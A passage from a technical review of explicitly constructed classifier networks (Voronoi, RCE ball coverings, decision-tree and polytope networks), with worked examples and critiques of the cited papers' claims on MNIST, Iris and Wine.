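| Cell of Q | −h₁ + h₃ − 0.5 | 0.5, output 1 | −0.5, output 0 |
| Cell of R | −h₂ − h₃ + 0.5 | −1.5, output 0 | 0.5, output 1 |
| Class A | P + Q − 0.5 | 0.5, output 1 | −0.5, output 0 |
| Class B | R − 0.5 | −0.5, output 0 | 0.5, output 1 |

A weight of −1 in an AND node reverses a test, so the cells on both sides of a bisector can share one first-layer node.

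The network computes the nearest-neighbour rule exactly. An AND node outputs 1 only if its example comes out closer in every comparison and is therefore the nearest, and the OR node then passes on that example's class. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so training accuracy is 100 percent unless two identical examples have different labels. On a bisector, the shared node above gives the tie to the first listed of its two examples if it outputs 1 at a sum of 0, and to the second if it outputs 0. Exactly one AND node therefore outputs 1 at every point.

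### How large the network gets

In *An Explicit Neural Network Construction for Piecewise Constant Function Approximation*, Wu and Xiu (2018) give a version with two hidden layers that outputs numbers instead of classes. Each of the n examples has its own n − 1 bisector nodes and one AND node, which makes n² hidden nodes. The output node multiplies each AND node's output by the value measured at that example and adds the results. Wu and Xiu prove that every AND node marks exactly one cell. But neighboring cells both include their shared border and use separate bisector nodes, so both AND nodes are active there, and on a border between examples with values 3 and 4 the network outputs 7.

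Wu and Xiu also bound the error for smooth functions by the function's steepest slope times the diameter of the largest cell. For evenly spread examples in d dimensions, that diameter shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). In their one-dimensional tests, the error fell in proportion to 1/n, which matches the bound. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many examples and about a million times as many nodes. Wu and Xiu call the network a practical tool for data in any number of dimensions, which is hard to accept given that growth. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the network would need 3.6 billion nodes.

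Many of the bisectors are unnecessary. Some border no cell, because other examples lie in between. Others separate examples with the same label, and Reed and Marks point out that these are unnecessary too. In the example above, h₂, h₃ and the node for R's cell can replace all eight nodes, since every point outside that cell belongs to class A. Reed and Marks also show a small diagram in which 17 bisectors separate the two classes, although three or four well-placed hyperplanes would probably be enough.

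*Structure training of neural networks* (Garga and Bose, 1994) applies the design to parity, where the input is a string of 0s and 1s and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. With three digits, the eight strings are the corners of a cube. They form 28 pairs, but three planes, one halfway along each axis, border all the cells. All three are necessary because neighbouring corners always have opposite labels. The network still finds the right corner when noise shifts every digit by less than a half.

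A different layout avoids comparing pairs. The nearest example is the one with the largest value of p·x − ½|p|², so n nodes can compute these values and a further step can pick the largest. For MNIST, that takes 60,000 nodes, not counting the step that picks the largest. Gentile and Sznaier (2001), in *An Improved Voronoi-Diagram-Based Neural Net for Pattern Classification*, also reduced the number of nodes substantially. They removed the second layer, but their network needs two extra time steps.

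Murphy contrasts the design's polynomial running time with training a neural network, which is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But that hardness result applies to finding weights for a network whose size is fixed in advance, whereas Murphy's network can grow with the data.

### How often the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong

Because a Voronoi network is the nearest-neighbour rule, theorems about the rule's errors apply to it directly. The best known, from Cover and Hart's *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (1967), compares the rule with the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of each class at every point to pick the most likely one. That classifier's error rate, R*, is above zero whenever identical measurements can have different labels.

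For two classes, the theorem says that as the number of training examples grows without limit, the rule's expected error rate approaches a value R with

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

So in the limit the rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. Cover and Hart show this for any number of classes, provided the training examples and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. They also required "suitably smooth" distributions. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, explains that this means the points must have a probability density, and both the density and the class probabilities must be continuous almost everywhere. Devroye proves the two-class result for all distributions of points with finitely many coordinates, which Stone had already shown implicitly.

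The bound holds because, with enough examples, the nearest one is so close to the new point that both have practically the same class probabilities. Their labels are then like two independent tosses of the same biased coin. If the less likely label has probability m, the two labels differ with probability m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m). The average of m over all points is R*. Since the curve 2m(1 − m) bends downward, its average is at most 2R*(1 − R*), its value at the average m.

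The bound is exact when m is the same everywhere. Suppose two classes are clearly separated and 10 percent of all labels, in both the training data and the new cases, are flipped at random. The best possible classifier ignores the flips and disagrees with 10 percent of the new labels. The nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with a new label when either that label or the stored one was flipped, but not both. Each of these cases has a probability of 9 percent (0.9 × 0.1), so the rule's error rate is 18 percent, even though it fits the training data perfectly.

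In the Voronoi diagram, every mislabelled example has a cell of the wrong class around it. More data makes these cells smaller, and Devroye's paper includes a lemma that the largest cell's share of the probability goes to zero if no single point has positive probability. But the number of wrong cells grows in proportion to the data, so together they still cover about 10 percent of the cases.

Letting the three nearest examples vote removes most of these errors. The table gives the share of agreement for very large samples. When the new rule classifies a training example, that example counts as one of its own three neighbours.

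| Rule | Agreement with training labels | With new noisy labels | With true classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| Majority of the three nearest | 91% | 87.8% | 97.2% |
| Best possible classifier | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The vote is more accurate on new cases because it overrules some of the training labels. If the number of voting neighbours keeps growing with the data, but their share of the data shrinks to zero, the error rate approaches R*. A Voronoi network can't gain accuracy this way, because it is designed to reproduce every training label.

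The theorem also gives no guarantee for any particular amount of data. Devroye notes that Cover and Hart's proof also covers other measures of distance, including the largest difference in any one pixel. People read MNIST digits almost without error, so R* must be small, and the limit is at most twice R*. Yet with this distance and 60,000 training images, the rule classified only 21 percent of new images correctly, as noted earlier. *Asymptotic Slowing Down of the Nearest-Neighbor Classifier* connects the slow approach to the limit with the "curse of dimensionality", the steep growth in the number of examples a method needs as the number of dimensions increases.

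### Balls that can only shrink

A Voronoi diagram gives every example its own cell, including examples deep inside their own class. A ball can cover many such examples at once. *A Neural Model for Category Learning* (Reilly, Cooper and Elbaum, 1982) described a network that places balls as examples arrive one by one. The network later became known as the restricted Coulomb energy (RCE) network, after a formula for the energy of electric charges.

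Reilly and colleagues assume that every input has length 1, so all inputs lie on a sphere. Each node stores one earlier example p, called a prototype, and has the weights λp, where λ (lambda) is a number above 1. It responds to an input x if λp·x is greater than 1. For vectors of length 1, p·x is the cosine of the angle between them, so the node responds to all inputs within an angle of arccos(1/λ) from p. These inputs form a cap on the sphere, and a larger λ means a wider cap. Two rules govern learning:

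- If no node of the correct class responds to an example, the network stores the example as a new prototype with a standard starting value of λ.
- If a node of a wrong class responds, its λ falls until the cap just excludes the example.

A cap never grows again. Reilly and colleagues explain that even a slightly larger cap has often led to errors before.

With a starting λ of 2, every new cap has a radius of 60°. Suppose examples on a circle arrive in the order A at 0°, A at 40°, B at 50°.

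1. The first example becomes a class A prototype with radius 60°.
2. The example at 40° already lies in that cap, so nothing changes.
3. The example at 50° becomes a class B prototype with radius 60°. It also lies in the class A cap, which shrinks to 50°.
4. On a second pass, the class A example at 40° lies in the class B cap, which shrinks to 10°.

After this, all three examples get the right class and further passes change nothing. One pass wasn't enough, because a new cap can cover earlier examples of another class.

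Repeated passes over the training data eventually stop changing the network if identical inputs always have the same label. Each example can become a prototype only once, because its own cap never shrinks enough to exclude it. Each cap can shrink only finitely many times, because every new radius is the distance to some training example. When the changes stop, every training example activates its own class and no other.

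An RCE network labels a new input "unidentified" if no node responds and reports "confusion" if nodes of several classes respond, regardless of how many respond from each class. A Voronoi network, by contrast, assigns a class to every point, however far it is from the data.

Reilly and colleagues tested the network on random points on a half-sphere. When one class formed a disc and the other a ring around it, with a gap between them, the network had stored 15 prototypes after 1,600 examples. When the border between the classes was wavy, it had stored 29 prototypes for one class alone after 20,000 examples. They also mention that this model and a related one were about 98 percent accurate on handwritten digits that were not in the training data.

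The assumption of equal length is restrictive because scaling every input to length 1 keeps its direction but discards its original length. A green, hard mango at (0.2, 0.2) and a brown, mushy one at (0.8, 0.8) would become the same point, so no covering could separate them.

### Lifting the data onto a sphere

Zhang and Zhang (1999), in *A Geometrical Representation of McCulloch–Pitts Neural Model and Its Applications*, showed how to give inputs equal length without losing information. They wanted to keep the ordinary step node, which they call the McCulloch–Pitts model after the researchers who proposed it in 1943. They argue that many intersecting hyperplanes in high dimensions are too complicated to analyse, and that replacing the weighted sum with a distance formula makes the nodes more complex.

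Their solution adds one coordinate. Choose a radius R at least as large as the length of the longest input, and lift each input x to

T(x) = (x, √(R² − |x|²)).

The squared length of T(x) is |x|² + R² − |x|² = R², so every lifted point lies on a sphere of radius R. The original coordinates remain unchanged, so different inputs stay different. For a centre c, the squared distance on the lifted data is

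|T(x) − T(c)|² = R² + R² − 2T(c)·T(x).

A node with weights T(c) and threshold θ outputs 1 when T(c)·T(x) > θ, which happens exactly when the distance between T(x) and T(c) is less than √(2R² − 2θ). The node's hyperplane therefore cuts a ball around T(c) out of the sphere, so a single step node represents the whole region. A box in the same space needed 2n + 1 ReLU nodes.

In the original space the region is a slightly distorted ball, an ellipse flattened along the line from the origin through the centre. With R = 5, for example, the centre (3, 0) lifts to (3, 0, 4). The points (4, 0) and (3, 1) are both at distance 1 from the centre, but their inner products with it after lifting are 24 and about 24.5, so a node with threshold 24.2 includes (3, 1) and excludes (4, 0). The flattening increases towards the edge of the data. A new input longer than R cannot be lifted, because that would require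 the square root of a negative number. Using |x|² as the extra coordinate would avoid both problems, since a hyperplane then cuts out an exact ball at any distance from the origin.

### How the covering algorithm chooses its balls

Min Zhang and Ling Zhang set out the full procedure in a later paper, *Study on the Method of Knowledge Discover Based on the Structured Covering* (2006). The procedure handles one class at a time, as follows.

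1. Pick any example of the class that no ball covers yet, and use it as the centre.
2. Find d₁, the largest inner product between the centre and an example of another class. This identifies the nearest example of another class.
3. Among the examples of the centre's own class with an inner product above d₁, find the smallest value, d₂. This identifies the farthest example that the ball can include.
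4. Set the threshold halfway, at (d₁ + d₂)/2.
5. Move the centre to the centre of gravity of the covered examples, project it back onto the sphere and recompute the threshold. If the new ball covers more examples, keep it and repeat this step.
6. Otherwise try a shifted centre, and return to step 5 if that covers more. If it doesn't, save the ball and go back to step 1.

Every ball is pure, because its threshold is above d₁. But the steps as printed don't check that a ball still contains its starting example after its centre moves. If the ball doesn't, the algorithm can pick the same example again and produce the same ball, so a program needs an extra check to guarantee that it finishes.

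Step 1 can pick any example, so the result depends on the order in which examples are picked. The size of each ball depends on the distance from the starting example to the nearest example of another class, and this size determines which examples remain to be covered. Consider points on a line, with R large enough for the lift to have almost no effect. Class A has examples at 0, 4 and 6, and class B has one at 7. If the algorithm starts from 0, the class B example is 7 away, so a ball of radius 6.5 covers all of class A. If it starts from 6, the class B example is only 1 away, so the ball has a radius of 0.7 and covers no other example. If it then picks 4 and finally 0, it ends with three balls for class A instead of one. This example leaves out the shifted centres of step 6, which the paper doesn't define precisely.

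The order can also affect new cases. The class B ball extends from about 6.3 to 7.7. A new point at 6.6 lies only in that ball under the first order, but also in the small class A ball around 6 under the second. In the 2006 paper, the coverings of different classes are supposed not to overlap, but the threshold rule only excludes other classes' training examples from each ball. RCE networks also depend on order. If the three examples on the circle arrive in reverse order of angle, repeated passes end with three prototypes instead of two.

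Later versions try to remove this dependence. *A New Classification Method Based on Neural Network Covering Algorithm* (2004) starts from the example in the densest part of the data. *A fast modified constructive-covering algorithm for binary multi-layer neural networks* expands its balls and adds nodes to correct the resulting errors, and its experiments showed no sensitivity to order. Zhao (2020), in *A Neural Network Classification Model Based on Covering Algorithm and Immune Clustering*, first groups the examples into clusters, then uses these to place the balls. The reported results don't show that clustering makes the network more accurate. Averaged over 50 tests, accuracy rose from 91.5 to 92.3 percent on Wine but fell from 89.9 to 88.1 percent on Zoo, a dataset of animals. For Iris, the paper prints 95.8 percent for the new method and 5.58 percent for the original, which is surely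 a misprint, since guessing among three equally common species would give 33 percent.

Older evidence suggests that the choice between cells, balls and conventional training affects computing resources more than accuracy. Lee and Lippmann compared eight classifiers on two speech tasks and two artificial ones, including nearest neighbours, a ball-based classifier and networks trained by gradient descent. Error rates were statistically equivalent on almost all tasks, but memory use and training time differed by orders of magnitude. Nearest-neighbour classifiers trained quickly but needed the most memory.

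Using balls reduces the memory needed, but label noise reduces the saving. A mislabelled example in the middle of a class needs its own ball, and no ball of the surrounding class can contain it. Zhang and Zhang's 2006 paper therefore allows a ball to contain a few examples of other classes, as long as a chosen share of its examples have the ball's label. The network then no longer has perfect training accuracy, as is also the case with the vote among three neighbours.

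## Networks built from decision trees

Balls can overlap and leave gaps, so a new point may lie in several regions or in none. A decision tree avoids both problems by splitting the input space in two, then splitting the pieces again, usually until each one contains training examples of only one class. The final pieces, called leaves, fill the whole space without overlapping. To classify a new point, the tree checks which side of each split the point is on until it reaches a leaf, which gives the point's class.

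In 1990, I. K. Sethi published a way to rewrite a decision tree as a neural network, called an "entropy net". According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), the first layer has a node for each split, the middle layer has an AND node for each leaf, and the output layer has an OR node for each class.

### One node for each split, leaf and class

XOR ("exclusive or") is a standard small problem that no single hyperplane can solve. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are positive, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are negative. A tree can solve it with three splits. The first, h₁, tests whether x ≥ 0.5. h₂ tests whether y ≥ 0.5 on the false branch, and h₃ does the same on the true branch. Two of the four leaves are positive.

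Hajnal, who worked out the same mapping independently, gives a rule for the AND nodes. A split gets weight 1 if the path to the leaf takes its true branch, −1 if the path takes its false branch, and 0 if the split is not on the path. The bias is 0.5 minus the number of weights equal to 1.

| Node | Weights | Bias | At (0, 0) | At (0, 1) | At (1, 0) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁: x ≥ 0.5? | 1 on x | −0.5 | output 0 | output 0 | output 1 | output 1 |
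| h₂: y ≥ 0.5? | 1 on y | −0.5 | output 0 | output 1 | output 0 | output 1 |
| h₃: y ≥ 0.5? | 1 on y | −0.5 | output 0 | output 1 | output 0 | output 1 |
| Leaf "h₁ false, h₂ true" | −1, 1, 0 | −0.5 | s = −0.5, output 0 | s = 0.5, output 1 | s = −1.5, output 0 | s = −0.5, output 0 |
| Leaf "h₁ true, h₃ false" | 1, 0, −1 | −0.5 | s = −0.5, output 0 | s = −1.5, output 0 | s = 0.5, output 1 | s = −0.5, output 0 |
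| Positive class (OR) | 1, 1 | −0.5 | output 0 | output 1 | output 1 | output 0 |

The rule works for any tree. If the path to a leaf has k true branches, the weighted outputs add up to k for a point in that leaf. For any other point, the total drops by 1 at each node on the path where the point takes the other branch. Adding the bias makes s equal to 0.5 for points in the leaf and at most −0.5 for all others. Even a point exactly on a hyperplane belongs to only one leaf, because both branches depend on the same first-layer node.

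A tree with m splits has m + 1 leaves, so the network needs m first-layer nodes and at most m + 1 AND nodes. With two classes, it needs AND nodes only for the leaves of one class. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that, conversely, every network with this structure computes the same function as some decision tree.

The network evaluates more tests per input than the tree. In a complete tree of height 10, a point goes through ten tests to reach a leaf, but the network evaluates all 1,023.

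Networks with step nodes also can't be trained by gradient descent. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) gives an exact version with ReLU nodes. Each split with weighted sum s gets two nodes, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). A leaf's score is the sum of all these nodes' outputs, except that each split on the leaf's path contributes only the node that is positive when the point turns toward the leaf. For the leaf that the point reaches, the omitted outputs are all zero, so that leaf has the highest score. At (0, 1) in the XOR example, it scores 1.5 and the other three leaves score 1, 1 and 0.5. Each class then takes the highest score among its leaves, much like the largest-term rule that repaired the box network.

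### Slanted splits

Each split so far tests one coordinate. An oblique decision tree tests a weighted sum of coordinates, so its hyperplanes can slant. Two oblique splits, x + y ≥ 0.5 and then x + y ≥ 1.5, are enough for XOR. The only positive leaf lies between the two lines, and its AND node has weights 1 and −1 and bias −0.5. That node can serve as the output, so the network has three nodes instead of six.

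The difference is large for images, where a split on one coordinate tests a single pixel. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2019) compared both kinds of tree on MNIST. Four of the five algorithms with single-pixel splits produced trees with about 800 to 940 leaves and a held-out accuracy of about 88 percent. An oblique tree built by an algorithm called TAO (tree alternating optimization) had about 178 leaves and reached 94.7 percent. TAO starts from a tree of fixed shape with random weights and improves its splits in turn.

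### Why the smallest set of hyperplanes is hard to find

Hajnal wants a network that classifies every training example correctly with as few nodes as possible. The naive recipe described earlier uses one hyperplane for every pair of a positive and a negative point, so with |P| positive and |N| negative points it needs |P||N| + |P| + 1 nodes. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) reports that the MNIST training set has 5,923 images of the digit 0 and 54,077 of other digits. With this recipe, recognising 0 alone would take about 320 million nodes. The paper on the construction says "more than 300,000", which understates the number about a thousandfold.

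One hyperplane can separate many pairs of opposite points at once, so we need far fewer hyperplanes than pairs. Choosing the fewest is a set cover problem, in which we pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item. Here the items are the pairs, and each set contains the pairs that one hyperplane separates. Set cover is NP-hard.

Hajnal concludes that finding the smallest set of hyperplanes is NP-hard too, because it is a set cover problem. This does not follow, since easy problems can also be written as set cover problems. A proof has to show that every set cover problem can be turned into a hyperplane problem.

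For splits on single coordinates, this is simple:

1. Give each set its own coordinate.
2. Place one positive point at the origin.
3. For each item, place a negative point with a 1 on the coordinates of the sets that contain the item and a 0 on the rest.

A split on one coordinate then separates the origin from exactly the items in that set, so the smallest number of splits equals the smallest number of sets. This argument fails for slanted hyperplanes, because a single test of whether the coordinates add up to at least 0.5 separates the origin from all the items at once. Hajnal's conclusion very likely holds for slanted hyperplanes too, but it needs a different proof. Zharmagambetov and colleagues credit Hyafil and Rivest (1976) with a related result, that building an optimal binary tree is NP-hard.

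The hardness applies only to finding the smallest network, not to reaching perfect training accuracy, which even the naive recipe does.

### Hajnal's way of choosing splits

Hajnal's method for two classes builds an oblique tree from the top down.

1. Fit a standard linear classifier to the examples in the current piece, which gives a hyperplane.
2. Keep the hyperplane's direction but shift it to the position that separates the most pairs of opposite examples.
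3. Split the piece along the hyperplane.
4. Repeat for each half that still contains both classes.
5. Turn the finished tree into a network with the rule above.

The hyperplane separates TP·TN + FP·FN pairs. Of the positive examples, TP lie on its positive side and FN on its negative side. Of the negative examples, TN lie on the negative side and FP on the positive side. The first product counts the pairs with both points on their correct sides, and the second counts those with both on their wrong sides.

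Hajnal's score avoids a weakness in Daniel and Yeung's rule for halving boxes, which ranked splitting off a single point above a nearly perfect division of 50 points from each class. Splitting off one point separates only 1 × 50 = 50 of the 2,500 pairs of points from opposite classes, while the nearly perfect division, with one point of each class on the wrong side, separates 49 × 49 + 1 × 1 = 2,402.

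Step 2 also prevents useless splits. Only about a tenth of MNIST images show any given digit, so a classifier could use a hyperplane that puts every image on the negative side and still be right about 90 percent of the time. Such a hyperplane separates no pairs, so shifting it to the best position moves it in among the data.

The fitted direction can still fail to split the data. In the four XOR points, both classes have the same average position, and logistic regression, one of the classifiers Hajnal uses, gives both coordinates a weight of 0. Changing the offset then cannot separate any of the points. Such exact symmetry is unlikely in real images, but a program can handle it by using the hyperplane halfway between any two points from opposite classes, which always separates at least that pair.

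To classify ten digits with a single tree, the method fits a hyperplane for each digit against all the others, shifts each hyperplane to its best position, and uses the hyperplane with the highest score. The aim is to split off large pure groups early.

Step 1 usually fits each hyperplane by adjusting its weights a little at a time, as conventional training does. But each fit involves only that one hyperplane and the examples in its piece, and the number of hyperplanes depends on the data.

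### Results on the MNIST training images

Hajnal built two kinds of network from the 60,000 training images. One has ten outputs, and the other consists of ten binary networks, one per digit. All the networks in the table classified every training image correctly.

| Network | Linear classifier used | Nodes | Parameters | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Linear discriminant analysis | 1,261 | 888,771 | 384 s |
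| Single network | Support vector machine | 723 | 410,489 | 2,070 s |
| Single network | Logistic regression | 567 | 298,871 | 582 s |
| Ten binary networks | Perceptron | 683 | 365,366 | 1,389 s |
| Ten binary networks | Support vector machine | 534 | 280,684 | 2,056 s |
| Ten binary networks | Logistic regression | 381 | 194,951 | 899 s |

The smallest single network has layers of 278, 279 and 10 nodes. Its 278 hyperplanes separate about 1.6 billion pairs of images that show different digits. The hyperplanes are described by 218,230 of its parameters. The other 80,641 only record the shape of the tree and the class of each leaf, and most of them are 0.

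The single network is larger than the ten binary networks combined. Hajnal expected it to be smaller, because the binary networks separate every pair of different digits at least twice. Most of the difference comes from the second layer, where the single network needs a node for each of its 279 leaves, while each binary network needs nodes only for the leaves of its own digit, 128 in total. The first layers are closer in size, with 278 nodes in the single network and 243 in the binary networks.

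Neither network is as small as possible. Hajnal's study of linear separability found that no hyperplane separates any one digit from all the rest, but that 0, 1 and 6 can each be separated from the other digits one at a time. Nine hyperplanes and one AND node are therefore enough to single out all the zeros, since each zero passes all nine tests and every other image fails at least one. This takes ten nodes, compared with 18 in Hajnal's binary network for 0. The same construction would replace 18 nodes for 1 and 24 for 6 with ten each.

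An earlier method by Hajnal also reached perfect training accuracy with only 310 nodes, in ten networks with one hidden layer each. But it required choosing their size in advance and adjusting their weights iteratively.

### What accuracy to expect on new images

Hajnal does not address generalisation and gives no held-out accuracy. The code is public, so anyone could measure this accuracy by running a finished network on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Until then, results for similar trees give a rough idea of what it would be.

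The closest match is probably *LHT* (Li, Xu and Armstrong, 2025), which builds a separate oblique tree for each class. It computes each hyperplane directly from the difference between the average example of the class and the average of the rest. Li and colleagues report 97.4 percent accuracy on held-out MNIST images. Their table lists 96.1 percent for an earlier version of Panda and colleagues' network, 95.0 for TAO, 94.0 for another oblique tree trained by gradient descent, and 85.5 for CART, a standard algorithm with single-coordinate splits.

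Accuracy in the low or mid-90s, in percent, therefore seems plausible for Hajnal's single network, but it could be lower. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested a TAO tree whose depth and weight penalty were tuned on held-out data, and it correctly classified 98.4 percent of the training images and 94.7 percent of new ones. Hajnal's trees have no depth limit or weight penalty.

The last splits are the most doubtful. In 784 dimensions, a hyperplane can divide up to 785 points in any way, unless the points line up in some special way. The limit is somewhat lower for MNIST because some pixels are black in every image. But when a mixed piece contains only a few hundred images, some hyperplane can probably separate them perfectly even if their labels are random. A clean split at that stage is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between digits.

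LHT's score may also be a poor predictor of how well Hajnal's ten binary networks perform. Each leaf in LHT gives a degree of membership, so the ten trees' outputs can be compared when they disagree. Hajnal's networks output only 0 or 1, and a new image can activate several of them or none. If each network were wrong on 1 percent of new images, as many as 10 percent of images could get at least one wrong output. The single network always gives exactly one answer, because every image reaches exactly one leaf.

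### The box algorithm as a decision tree

Daniel and Yeung's boxes are the leaves of a decision tree, since each halving is a split on one coordinate with the threshold fixed at the middle of the box. Sethi's mapping therefore applies to their coverings unchanged, and it gives a much smaller network. For ten boxes on the four coordinates of Iris, Daniel and Yeung's design uses 90 nodes before the output layer, nine for each box. Sethi's mapping uses 19, one for each of the tree's nine splits and ten leaves.

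The tree version also avoids the faults in their output formula. An AND node outputs exactly 0 for every point outside its box, so distant boxes can't lower a class's score and neighbouring ones can't outweigh the right box. A training point on a shared face belongs to only one of the two boxes. Points outside the starting box also get a class, because the outermost leaves extend without limit.

Ordinary tree algorithms place each threshold between training examples, so every leaf contains at least one example. Daniel and Yeung instead halve boxes regardless of where the examples lie, so some boxes are empty and they need a separate step to fill them.

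Sethi published the general idea behind Daniel and Yeung's approach 29 years before they did, and Brent (1991) already described building a neural network from a decision tree as "by no means new". Daniel and Yeung cite no work on decision trees, and they call their approach "novel" and their algorithm "the first in a new class of algorithms for constructive deep learning". Their own additions are the limits on the boxes' shape, the filling step and the ReLU encoding of each box.

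Hajnal found Sethi's 1990 paper only after developing the method, and acknowledges that Sethi came first. The slanted splits also have precedents. *A Survey of Neural Trees* mentions two earlier methods for turning oblique trees into networks, and *Learning ON Large Datasets Using Bit-String Trees* (2025) lists several kinds of tree that fit a support vector machine or a similar classifier at each split. One of these trees also separates the most distinct class from all the others.

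An ordinary decision tree is therefore a natural benchmark for the box network, but Daniel and Yeung did not test one. In Zharmagambetov and colleagues' comparison, trees with single-coordinate splits scored 93 to 95 percent on held-out Iris flowers and 85 to 94 percent on Wine. The box network scored similarly, with 95 to 96 percent on Iris and 87 percent on Wine, although the data preparation and test splits differed. The trees mostly fall well short of the 98 percent that other classifiers reach on Wine. Poor scaling can't explain this, because rescaling a coordinate doesn't change which examples such a tree can separate. Some of the box network's shortfall on Wine probably comes from the shape of its regions as well.

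## Networks built from convex polytopes

The leaves of an oblique decision tree are convex polytopes that fill the input space without overlapping. In *Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset*, Lee, Mammadov and Ye (2024) instead use polytopes that can overlap, leave gaps and be subtracted from one another, so a few of them can describe a complicated class. Lee and colleagues construct a network from such a covering, and also recover a covering from a network trained by gradient descent.

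### One hidden node for each face

Lee and colleagues show that one hidden layer of ReLU nodes, with one node per face, can mark a convex polytope. The proof cuts the polytope into pyramids and compares volumes. For a polytope in d dimensions with volume V, let Aₖ be the area of face k, and let sₖ(x) be the signed distance from a point x to that face's hyperplane, positive on the inner side and negative on the outer side. This distance is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant, so one node can compute it.

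1. If x is inside, the pyramids that have x as their tip and the faces as their bases fill the polytope exactly. Each has volume Aₖsₖ(x)/d, so these volumes add up to V.
2. The total is itself a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Since it equals V throughout the inside, the coordinates must cancel out, and the total equals V outside as well. Some of the distances are negative there.
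3. A ReLU replaces the negative distances with 0. The total is then still V inside the polytope but more than V outside.
4. The network therefore computes T(x) = 1 + M(V − the total after ReLU), where M is a large positive number. T is 1 inside and less than 1 outside.

For the unit square, the pyramids are triangles, each with half the area of its side's length (1) times the distance.

| Side | Distance s | Triangle at (0.5, 0.5) | Triangle at (1.5, 0.5) | The same after ReLU |
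|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | x | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right | 1 − x | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bottom | y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top | 1 − y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

At (0.5, 0.5), T = 1 + M(1 − 1) = 1. At (1.5, 0.5), T = 1 + M(1 − 1.25) = 1 − 0.25M, which is −1 if M = 8. At a small distance t outside the middle of a side, T = 1 − Mt/2. With M = 8, T stays positive up to 0.25 outside the square, and a larger M makes this margin as small as needed.

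The pyramids are unnecessary. The excess over V comes only from the distances that the ReLU removed, so T = 1 − (M/d) Σₖ Aₖ·ReLU(−sₖ). This is Daniel and Yeung's total Θ for a box, with each side weighted by its area. Nodes that point outwards give the same function directly, without computing a volume. They also work for unbounded polytopes, where the pyramid proof fails. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (Lee and Ye, 2023), an earlier version of this work, states that the volume must be finite, but the 2024 paper omits this condition.

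### Polytopes that count for and against a class

T falls without limit as a point moves away from the polytope. Lee and colleagues put each T through another ReLU, as in the repaired box formula, to keep distant polytopes from lowering the total. Each second-layer node then outputs 1 inside its polytope and 0 beyond the margin.

Lee and colleagues define a polytope-basis cover of a class as a collection of polytopes P₁, P₂, … and Q₁, Q₂, … such that every point of the class lies in more P's than Q's, and no other point does. The output node computes the number of P's containing the input point, minus the number of Q's containing it, minus ½.

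For a hexagon with a pentagonal hole, the hexagon is a P and the pentagon is a Q. The output is 1 − 0 − ½ = ½ in the solid part, 1 − 1 − ½ = −½ in the hole, and 0 − 0 − ½ = −½ outside.

Their Theorem 3.4 gives the size of the network. If the polytopes have m faces in total, the first hidden layer needs m nodes and the second needs one node per polytope. For the hexagon with the hole, the first hidden layer needs 6 + 5 = 11 nodes and the second needs two.

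Subtracting one polytope from another can save many hidden nodes. Lee and Ye consider a thin ring in the shape of a regular polygon with k sides. Covering it with one triangle per side takes 3k faces and k polytopes, but subtracting a smaller polygon from a larger one takes only 2k faces and two polytopes. For k = 12, that is 26 hidden nodes instead of 48.

The paper's main illustration is a Swiss roll, a dataset in the plane whose two classes coil around each other. Two P's and two Q's with a total of 20 faces are enough to separate the classes, so the network has hidden layers of 20 and 4 nodes. Every point of one class lies in exactly one more P than Q, and every point of the other class lies in as many P's as Q's.

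Lee and colleagues state the theorem for any two disjoint sets, but it needs a gap between them. Suppose one class is a square including its edges and the other is everything outside. The square alone is a valid cover, but a ReLU network's output changes continuously, so it can't be positive on the edge and negative immediately beyond it. A finite training set without contradictory labels always has a gap between the classes, so the construction works for actual training data.

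Liu and Yang (2026) show in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that a ReLU network can separate two classes with some margin if and only if finitely many closed convex sets can cover each class, with a positive distance between any two sets from opposite classes. Two hidden layers are then enough. When both classes are bounded, as training data always is, the condition means that the classes are a positive distance apart, and one hidden layer suffices if it is wide enough.

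Liu and Yang also describe two classes that no single hidden layer of finite width can separate, even though the classes are 2 apart. The classes are made from the eight corner regions of three-dimensional space in which every coordinate is at least 1 or at most −1. Regions with an odd number of negative coordinates form one class, and regions with an even number form the other. For a finite training set, the second layer in Lee and colleagues' design isn't strictly necessary, but it provides a node for each polytope.

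### How many nodes a class requires

A network can sometimes represent a polytope with fewer nodes than the polytope has faces. The outputs of the three ReLU nodes for the triangle in the first worked example add up to 0 inside the triangle. The points where they add up to at most 0.5 form a hexagon, in which x, y and x + y each run from −0.5 to 1.5. Three nodes produce six sides because each node's line crosses the hexagon's border twice, and the border bends at each crossing. The drawback is that the nodes no longer correspond to individual sides.

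Lee and colleagues derive a lower bound from this. For a polygon with five or more sides, a network with one hidden layer needs at least half as many nodes as the polygon has sides. In d dimensions, the bound for polytopes with many faces is half the number of faces plus d − 2, although the proof covers only particular polytopes. With more hidden layers, the bound applies to a product of the layers' widths, so a deeper network might work with a narrower first layer.

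They also state that half as many hidden nodes as sides is enough for every polygon with at least five sides, which can't be right. Three hidden nodes would then be enough for any hexagon, but a network of that size has only nine numbers that affect the shape of its border, and fixing the six corners of an arbitrary hexagon takes twelve.

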